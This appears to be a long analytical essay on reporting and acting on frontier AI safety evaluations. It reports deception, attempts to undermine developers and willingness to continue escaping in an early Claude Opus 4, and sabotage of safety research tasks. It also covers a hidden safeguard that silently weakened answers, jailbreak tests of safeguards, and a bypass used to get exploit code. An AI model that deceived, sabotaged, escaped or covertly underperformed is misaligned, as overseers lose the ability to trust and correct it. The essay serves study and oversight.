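The evaluator can't conclude this from 100 trials, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would often succeed only 18 times. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of trials. For a true rate of 20%, the standard error is four percentage points. The observed 18% is only half a standard error away, so 20%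 is well inside the interval, which runs from about 12% to 27%. A usable version of the finding reads:

> We tested checkpoint B of the model from 3 to 7 March, without refusal training or content filters. It succeeded in 18 of 100 independent attempts (95% interval 12% to 27%), each limited to two hours and $40. The previous model succeeded in 6 of 100 under the same conditions, and specialists succeeded in 31% of their attempts. We spent only two days improving the scaffolding, so a determined user could probably do better. The developer requires stronger safeguards at 20%. We decided before testing that 12 or fewer successes would count as below that level and 28 or more as above it, so our result does not show whether the model is above or below it. We recommend that the developer apply the stronger safeguards unless further tests rule out a rate of 20%. The developer gave us free access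 but did not pay us and could not change our conclusions.

The limits of 12 and 28 come from the same formula. With 100 trials, the whole interval is below 20% only if the count is 12 or lower, and above 20% only if it is 28 or higher. An evaluator who calculates these limits before testing may also find that the planned test is too small. If the observed rate stayed at 18%, the evaluator would need about 1,540 trials to exclude 20% from the interval, and the extra trials would cost about $58,000.

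Even then, the interval would cover only chance variation between trials, not the gains from better scaffolding. In a case like this, the developer may do better to apply the safeguards than to pay for more trials.

### What published reports leave out

Few reports include all the details readers need to check and use their findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the threat a test is relevant to to the interpretation of its results. Reed and two colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the three scored the report independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

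The overall results cover 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight for at least one test and partly met another eight, and no report met the remaining seven. Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the capability, or a description of what result would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

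The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, and McCaslin helped write the standard as well as apply it, so the scores don't show that anyone broke a rule. The missing conditions are still a problem by any standard. Critics argued in 2025 that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their safety claims. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company concluded that the model had not reached its High threshold and did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it didn't publish, so the gap in its public argument doesn't show that o3 was dangerous.

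*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored how well 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 described the circumstances of their tests, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine items. The average score per item was 0.86. Scores were highest for the limitations of the tests (1.30), what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15), and lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15). Only three reports covered how the organisation chose evaluators, or the evaluators' conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people who supplied human baselines. No report stated when its findings would become obsolete.

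The sample included both developers' papers about new models, such as DeepSeek's, and reports by outside evaluators, and this mix probably lowered the averages. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44, although Bowen and colleagues criticised Google for testing that model only with safeguards. A report can therefore score well on a general checklist and still omit what a reader needs for a decision about release. One paragraph stating who chose the evaluator, who paid and who could edit the text would close the gap on conflicts of interest. SecureBio has published principles for its own assessments that build on the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions.

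*Evaluation Cards*, a tool that gathers published results into a common format, covers far more material in less depth. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. There were 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries for these pairs included none of the settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

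The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the tool looks for, or about three of 28 fields. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the tool had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark did not yet have one. Some settings may likewise be missing because the tool could not extract them, not only because evaluators did not publish them. The figures on independent checks are harder to attribute to the tool. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

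### System cards in 2026

Later reviews use other criteria, so they can't show how much reporting has improved since the three STREAM assessments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because those results relied on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable through the public interface. It found similar practices at the other companies, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about how its models compared with competitors' models and whether test answers had appeared in the training data.

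Simula's more serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed two regressions beneath a reassuring headline. The card includes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The new model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. An official who read only the summary could conclude that safety had improved. OpenAI documented comparable regressions in GPT-5.5.

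Some newer cards are more open about uncertainty. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain, but readers still need to know which conclusions are weaker as a result.

Many claims in the wider body of AI documentation also lack good support. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims in 68 model cards from Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported. The sample probably contains few frontier system cards, so the results describe public AI documentation in general better than they describe the leading developers' documentation.

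### Evidence that better reporting changes decisions

The examples of o3, GPT-5.4 and AISI's token budget show that details of method can change a result or its meaning, but not that a developer or an official made a different decision because a report included them. The case for disclosing conflicts of interest is based mostly on experience in other fields.

Ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues indicated that evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have little time and often read for the main points. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, and all of the policy participants wanted clear takeaways. *Evaluation Cards* therefore has a plain-language view that gives what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for, while technical readers can open the settings separately. This is a good layout for any report, although the interviews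 only show what readers prefer and don't show how they act.

The best evidence comes from a case where the conclusion was tied to a threshold. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features after deciding that the model had reached its Critical level. But nobody knows whether the company would have acted on the same results without a written rule. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning officials different versions of one finding, such as the weak and usable versions above, and asking what they would do next.

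### Opposite readings of the same result

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht doubts that findings persuade people who disagree about AI risk. A typical finding is that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions. Readers who already worry about AI risk focus on the dangerous act, while sceptics focus on the conditions and reply that the evaluator prompted the model to misbehave. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal.

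He gives no data on how readers respond, but the claim fits AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. One reader could stress that nobody had asked for the attacks, and another that AISI had switched off classifiers that are always on for customers. They would have less to argue about if the results covered the model both with and without the classifiers.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI had a commercial reason to read its own cyber tests of Astra favourably, but it treated the model as Critical. When a developer sets a threshold in advance, readers also have less room to reinterpret the result, although they may argue about the threshold instead.

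Leicht proposes that evaluations lead to a recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. He also wants a clear statement of whether a finding is a warning about the current model or about later ones. Otherwise, he argues, developers will keep releasing models alongside alarming results, no disaster will follow, and officials will learn to ignore the next warning. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was still a recent example, and his complaint that such results had no effect on releases is now out of date, because OpenAI's tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those tests were internal, so they don't show that an outside recommendation would have had the same effect.

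The main counterargument is that evaluators don't know enough to make a recommendation about release. The decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, what benefits the model offers and how well the developer's other safeguards work. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, had no mandate to assess the company's repairs, so they could not responsibly have advised it to resume or stop its work. An evaluator who opposes a release may also look like a campaigner to readers who accept more risk.

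Leicht concedes that recommendations strain an evaluator's mandate and suggests that another body could combine several results and make the recommendations instead. That would better fit his other proposal, to separate evaluators from the politics of AI safety. But the body would need to work quickly to give its advice before the release.

Evaluators can still make narrower recommendations. In the invented example, the evaluator applied the developer's own 20% rule, so it did not have to decide how much risk society should accept. Where no rule exists, an evaluator can recommend fixing a specific weakness or running another test before release. The overall release decision should stay with someone who has the authority and information to weigh the other considerations.

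It is unclear whether developers act more often on findings that come with a recommendation. Researchers could make a first comparison by recording which of the 179 findings in the Belfer Center study included a recommendation. They would have to account for severity, since evaluators are probably more likely to make recommendations about the worst problems.

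## Working with the developer from finding to fix

Evaluators usually take a serious finding to the developer before publishing it, because normally only the developer can repair the model, and releasing a working attack too early helps attackers. In a complete exchange, the evaluator notifies the developer privately, and the developer reproduces and fixes the problem. The evaluator then tests the repaired version, both sides publish what happened, and the evaluator checks the next model for the same weakness.

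### Who can hold up a fix

The developer controls most of these steps, but an evaluator can cause delays too.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The evaluator sends the finding, the exact version tested and enough detail to repeat the test | The evaluator, by waiting for complete results; the developer, by giving access late |
| Reproduction | The developer's staff produce the same behaviour | The evaluator, by holding back transcripts; the developer, by disputing the test conditions |
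| Fix | The developer changes the training, the safeguards or the terms of access | The developer's leadership, by putting the launch first |
| Retest | The evaluator repeats the test on the repaired version and tries new variants | The developer, by not sharing that version; the evaluator, by moving staff to other work |
| Publication | One or both sides describe the flaw and the repair without explaining the attack | Either side, if the contract requires both to approve the text |
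| Follow-up | The evaluator tests the next model | The developer, by withholding access; the evaluator's funders |

Testing can quickly use up the short time before a release. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, AISI adds manual work that takes another week or two. Expert attacks and studies with human participants can take several weeks. These times leave little room in a schedule as short as GPT-6 Astra's, so it helps to send the developer an interim finding and continue testing while the developer's staff try to reproduce it.

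Reproducing a finding gives the developer's safety staff evidence from their own systems, which they may need if they want colleagues to delay a launch. It also helps them find the cause of the bad behaviour, which outsiders can observe but usually only the developer's engineers can trace to something in the training.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic found a cause of this kind while preparing Claude Opus 4. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes early versions that followed harmful system prompts far too readily. System prompts are the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. Some of these early versions would help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to in the system prompt. Anthropic needed several rounds of repairs, one of which restored a training dataset that the company had left out by accident.

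Apollo Research tested an early version under contract, before Anthropic had repaired this fault. Apollo looked for sabotage and deception in scenarios where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. It found that the model deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The model also tried to undermine its developers' intentions in several ways that Apollo thought would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo judged that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm while scheming, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

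Anthropic replied that the tests were artificial. Most of the system prompts included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the names of some companies revealed that the scenarios were fictional. Anthropic therefore doubted that the results showed how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, but it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, highly concerning. This interpretation was right, because an artificial scenario can exaggerate bad behaviour in both models without explaining why one is so much worse.

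It is hard to tell how much Apollo's advice influenced Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, and it didn't credit Apollo in its summary of the fixes. Apollo also tested a snapshot of a model still in training, which Anthropic might never have released even without Apollo's advice. A case like this could easily be left out of a count such as the Belfer Center's, which found documented responses to 14% of serious findings.

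The clearest gap is that Anthropic had no results from rerunning Apollo's scenarios on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. Anthropic may have been right, but it had made the fixes, chosen the replacement tests and judged the results itself. Apollo already had the original scenarios, so repeating them would probably have taken much less work than the first round. Readers would then have known whether the behaviour that led to Apollo's advice was gone.

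The card also reports that if Claude Opus 4 believed it had already started to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic discovered that its ordinary training did little to discourage this. It added targeted training only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic accepted this because the model seldom started such attempts and because the company believed its security would stop them.

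Anthropic deserves credit for printing Apollo's advice in Apollo's own words. If it had reported only that an outside group had tested the model and that its own staff had dealt with the concerns, nobody outside the two organisations could have asked about the missing retest.

### Repeated tests by the British and American institutes

AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, worked with Anthropic for much longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of cooperation that began with consultations and grew into ongoing testing. The two institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before and after the company released the models the classifiers protect.

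In response to the findings, Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. It also improved its detection of disguised requests, so that the safeguard would catch harmful content in forms the testers had not tried. One universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across many kinds of harmful request, led the company to restructure the safeguard itself, because blocking that single attack would have left similar ones open. The redesign is probably the most valuable of these repairs, since attackers can often get around a narrow patch with a small change. It is also good evidence of influence, because Anthropic publicly attributed a specific and substantial change to an outside finding.

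The testers could work this way because they had unusually deep access. Anthropic gave them prototypes of safeguards, models with every level of protection from none to full, and documents that included known vulnerabilities. They could also see the classifiers' scores in real time and use them to adjust their next attempt. At critical times, the two sides were in contact every day. The testers could therefore report a finding, and Anthropic could fix it and have them attack again, without waiting for the next product launch. The testers could also keep building on what they had learned about the system.

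The same access makes the findings a poor measure of how fast a criminal could succeed, because a criminal would have neither the documents nor the scores. Anthropic's account also gives no success rates from before and after the repairs, and the company chose which findings to describe. The institutes saw later versions of the safeguards, so they could check the repairs, but readers can't see how well each one worked.

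OpenAI published an account of its own work with the institutes at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduces both companies' posts as explanations of how they and the institutes found and fixed vulnerabilities, and confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The exchange probably happened as described, since the tester and the companies agree about it, though all of them had reasons to present a voluntary partnership as a success.

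A developer that gave this kind of access for one model can also withhold it for the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, when only selected US organisations could use the model. AISI can still find flaws in a later review, but it lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

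### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures that seem to show safeguards improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every other system it had tested.

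The UK government announced that the time had risen "between model generations", which suggests two versions of the same product. AISI described the two only as leading systems released six months apart. If they came from different developers, the comparison might mainly show that one company had invested more in safeguards. AISI saw differences that large among models of the same age. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

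Part of the 40-fold difference may also come from one unrepaired weakness in the first system. The tester got past that system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, whereas the second system required a new jailbreak. If the first developer had fixed that weakness, the tester might have needed hours there too.

Repeated testing probably explains some of the rest, but it's impossible to tell how much from AISI's figures. AISI credits extra layers of protection, such as new safety training and real-time monitoring, along with greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Outside testers contributed directly to those efforts and also influenced the layers, as Anthropic's redesign shows. Developers' own testers and engineers were working on the same safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much credit each group deserves.

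Safeguards seem to improve mainly because developers spend time and money on them, rather than because models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

AISI could measure the effect of a round of repairs if developers saved the safeguards from before and after it. Two groups of equally skilled testers who had not seen the earlier attacks would each attack one version, with the same underlying model. The difference in how long the groups took to break the safeguards would show how much the repairs helped. A second comparison, using a version with only the repairs that outside evaluators prompted, would show how much of that improvement came from the evaluators.

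### Newer tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That is slightly less than the time for the second system in the earlier comparison, so the rise from minutes to hours did not simply continue. But cyber safeguards have to let through a lot of legitimate security work and may be harder to design than biological ones.

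OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. Both sides had apparently done what the exchange required up to that point, yet the public still had no independent check of the fix. An evaluator can guard against this by asking the developer to confirm, before the retest starts, that the test version matches the one customers will use.

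Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June while AISI was still testing it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the interim results. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. AISI warned that these times can't be compared with those for other models, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

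Anthropic also ran a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for successful attacks. Participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. They had to complete whole tasks, could not automate their attacks through the programming interface, and could not go back a step after being blocked. AISI's early success was in getting single answers, which is easier, so the two results are compatible. But a developer that relied on the bounty alone might not have learned how quickly an expert could get those answers.

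The most useful result for anyone planning a retest came from Trajectory Labs, another outside tester. It had developed a jailbreak for one task against an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The changes to the safeguards had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness. If Trajectory Labs had only repeated the original attack, it might have reported that the changes had solved the problem.

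Trajectory Labs also spent about five days using an automated attack technique that the UK AI Security Institute had said in February could defeat the best-defended systems. The team got answers to some individual questions but found no universal jailbreak. This is modest evidence that the newer safeguards were harder to defeat, because the technique had worked on the strongest earlier systems. A team with more time or more experience with the technique might still have succeeded.

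### The disclosure on page 13

Anthropic changed another of Fable 5's safeguards after public criticism, though no evaluator had reported a flaw in it. The 319-page system card, published on 9 June 2026, disclosed on page 13 that the company would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. Its examples were building systems to prepare models' initial training, setting up large-scale training infrastructure and designing AI chips. The model would still answer such requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user.

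Anthropic has since replaced this passage in the card. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog the day after the launch, and the card's list of changes confirms that an earlier version described a different safeguard. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company's other new restrictions, including those on cybersecurity and biology, openly switched the user to a less powerful model.

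Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it was worried about the companies most willing to ignore those terms.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the disclosure "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "shockingly hostile". Critics told Anthropic that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Evaluators testing the public model's ability to do AI research might also have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic's hidden limit had caused it.

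Within two days, Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison quotes the company telling *Wired* it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic recorded the change in the system card on 11 June. In its apps, Fable 5 now passed these requests to an Opus model and notified the user. Through the API, it blocked them by default and returned a reason. AI Central's *Grounded* points out that the restriction remained. Willison welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. A day later, a US export order led the company to disable the model.

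The evidence that readers caused this change is better than in most cases of influence. Anthropic reversed a decision it had defended days earlier, apologised for it, and recorded the new behaviour in a dated list. It is less clear that the change made anyone safer. A rival who receives a weak answer without explanation may waste time on it, while one who sees a block knows to try another model or rephrase the request. Anthropic may have given up some protection to be honest with its customers, but this was probably still the right choice because it needs researchers to trust its products.

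### When to use private exchange and public pressure

Private exchange works best for flaws that outsiders could exploit and that engineers need time to repair. The critics of page 13 could not have helped Anthropic redesign a classifier. If AISI had published its jailbreaks to force a faster repair, attackers could have used them in the meantime. But a developer can fail to act on a private finding without anyone else noticing.

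Public pressure worked quickly on Fable 5 because readers could understand the problem without running a test, many of them were customers, and Anthropic could change the safeguard in days. Few safety findings have all these advantages. A subtle tendency to deceive, like the one Apollo measured, is much harder to explain and may take several rounds of training to reduce.

Evaluators can combine the two by agreeing on a publication date before the tests begin. If the developer has fixed the flaw by then, the evaluator reports the fix and the retest result. If not, the evaluator reports that a serious weakness has not been fixed and leaves out the details an attacker would need. The evaluator should also save a copy of every version of the system card it relies on. Anthropic listed its changes to the Fable 5 card, but the current version no longer contains the sentences that caused the dispute.

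Public criticism may also correct mistaken beliefs inside the company. If a developer releases a dangerously misaligned model, most of its employees will probably believe the model is safe, perhaps because of the company's own risk assessment, which could rest on weak evidence. An outside reader who shows that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that the model might have recognised that it was being tested, could persuade people with the power to stop the release. This would matter most when staff are too busy or too invested in the launch to check the argument themselves.

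The Fable 5 dispute gives this argument some support. Anthropic had considered objections to the hidden safeguard before launch. It had also interviewed its own models about the design and judged their central concerns resolved. Outsiders then raised an objection that the company accepted almost at once. In its account of the work with AISI and CAISI, Anthropic also credits the institutes with testing its assumptions and showing where its threat models needed more evidence. But a company can apologise to end criticism without changing its mind, and neither example shows that employees changed their view of a model's risk. Staff surveys before and after a critical review would be better evidence.

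Harsh scrutiny can also discourage disclosure. People could criticise Anthropic's hidden limit because its system card described it. A competitor that left a similar limit out of its card would have escaped the criticism, and its users would have been worse off. Critics can reduce this effect by questioning other developers too. Here, they could have asked OpenAI and Google whether their models also deliberately give weaker answers without telling the user, and treated a refusal to answer as worse than Anthropic's disclosure.

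## Informing governments through repeated contact

Most officials can't reproduce a finding before deciding whether to believe it, as a developer's engineers can, and many first see an evaluator's name on the cover of a report. Research on environmental policy suggests that officials in this position respond mainly to contact with the experts before and after publication, and much less to the document.

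### Evidence from environmental assessments

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a book of case studies on subjects such as climate change, biodiversity, acid rain and water management. It defines an assessment as an organised effort to assemble knowledge and publish it in a form that helps people make decisions. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are probably the best-known example. The researchers wanted to know why some assessments led governments to act differently while others had little effect.

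Midway through the project, they concluded that the reports were the wrong focus in almost every case. They had first expected a report's influence to depend mostly on its contents and on how closely its authors were tied to its users. Influence seemed to come instead from the longer process in which scientists, officials and other interested people gathered data, argued about it and explained it to one another, which Clark and colleagues call the coproduction of knowledge. People who help choose the question are more likely to find the answer relevant and the procedure fair.

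Liliana Andonova's comparison of how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank supports this view. She attributes the countries' different responses to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to producing the final reports. Similarly, David Cash found that the effect of information about the aquifer on farmers' water use in the US High Plains depended on relationships between scientists and decision makers at several levels. Susanne Moser found that projections of rising seas had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to slower changes in how people dealt with the issue. A search for policies that cite a finding would miss most of this influence.

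Other chapters attribute more of the assessments' influence to politics. Stacy VanDeveer links the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mainly to the changing political situation there, and Wendy Torrance draws a similar conclusion about a 1985 climate assessment that succeeded where earlier ones had failed. Clark and colleagues present their conclusions as propositions for later researchers to test. The book is good evidence that repeated contact can help, but it can't show how much that contact adds when the politics are unfavourable.

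David Cash and other researchers argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific advice works better when institutions manage the boundary between experts and decision makers through communication, translation and mediation. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings. Experts and officials often disagree about what counts as reliable evidence, what makes a procedure fair and how to express uncertainty. For example, an evaluator and a minister can both say "jailbreak" and picture very different dangers. Even if a report defines the word, the evaluator will only find out that the minister has misunderstood it by talking with them.

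### How far the comparison with AI goes

The UK's Zero Energy test resembles the successful environmental cases. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the test's design, so its experts already knew what the test measured and where it was unrealistic, and could quickly turn a technical result into advice. They might have issued similar advice after only reading the report, but they would first have had to learn these things about the test.

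The comparison is weakest on independence. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, while a climate scientist can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Environmental assessors can make their work more legitimate by inviting everyone with a stake in the result to take part. If an AI evaluator does the same, the best-informed participant works for the company being tested and may own shares in it. Excluding the company's engineers would make the test worse because they have knowledge the evaluator needs, but other readers have reason to ask how much the company shaped the evaluation's questions.

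AI models also change much faster than aquifers. Officials and scientists could build trust over several rounds of an environmental assessment. But a frontier model may go on sale weeks after its first serious test, so any useful relationship has to be in place before the model exists.

Much of the contact between AI evaluators and governments is private. Clark and colleagues studied only public advice, because earlier research led them to suspect that very different factors determine the influence of private advice. Their findings don't establish that closed briefings work the same way.

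### Government institutes, agreements and briefings

The most direct channel is an institute inside a ministry. AISI's staff are colleagues of the officials who write the UK's AI policy and can bring in specialists from other parts of government, as they did for Zero Energy.

In the United States, the main formal channel has been a set of voluntary agreements. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements let government testers build up knowledge of a company's models over several releases. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Legislators and the public couldn't see what the testers had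 learned, and officials had no equivalent view of companies outside the agreements.

Closed briefings reach people who will never read a technical report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies while the government was preparing and introducing an executive order on AI. Closed briefings let officials ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they also let a company present its evidence unchallenged unless officials have invited an independent evaluator.

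The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an environmental assessment. Governments agreed to it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a large group of independent experts who summarise the published research. A panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies advises them. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report goes out of date too quickly. The report gives governments without a testing institute a common account of the evidence, and the panel gives their officials a reason to discuss it with the experts. But the report relies on published research, so it cannot cover results that companies keep confidential. It also makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with different views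 to accept it but leaves each of them to work out what to do.

### Fable 5 from release to recall

The most forceful American response to a safety finding so far did not come through any of these channels. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

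Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service.

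At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg saw the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Business Standard published its account as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

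Anthropic and the government then held virtual meetings about specific security issues, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

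In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

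Amazon's finding therefore led to a specific repair, and Anthropic publicly credited the finding for it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. That would put the case at the highest step on the developer scale, a repeated test. But Anthropic had judged the finding minor, yet accepted a less convenient product to fix it. Anthropic would probably not have moved so fast without the order.

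### The reasons the government gave

American officials said little publicly about why they acted. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, reports the view of one unnamed senior official. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the letter that allowed Mythos 5 to return, and CNA reports Lutnick's final statement.

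| Date in June | What the official said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Lutnick gave no basis for the order, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence | Business Standard |
| 14 | An unnamed official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust | Lawrence |
| 26 | Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments | *Fable's Return and Fallout* |
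| 30 | Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" | CNA |

None of these statements cites Amazon's finding as the reason. Anthropic and press reports made that link. It is very likely correct, since the talks dealt with security issues and the new classifier targets that technique. However, the government did not explain why this weakness justified this response.

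The terms of the order suggest a wider concern about who could reach the underlying model, whatever its safeguards. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well. He also restricted access only for foreign nationals, even though an American criminal could have used the same technique. Officials may also have chosen export law, which applies to foreigners, because it was the quickest legal power available.

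The unnamed official complained about Anthropic's conduct. If the official described the decision accurately, the government was reacting partly to how the company handled the warning, and a company on better terms with the White House might have received a phone call about the same evidence.

### The points Anthropic disputed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked, but objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that if governments recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

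Anthropic later published more evidence on how much the technique added. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. If these results are right, the order did very little to keep this particular capability from foreign militaries, because a Chinese model could already do the same work.

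This is the right comparison, since the danger of a bypass depends on how much it adds to the tools an attacker already has. But Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and had a product to get back on the market. Its first statement also left out the demonstration code, which the company disclosed only on 30 June. Anthropic may have needed time to study the report, but an official who already knew about the code would have found the first statement not fully candid.

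CAISI could have settled much of this by publishing its own comparison. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong."

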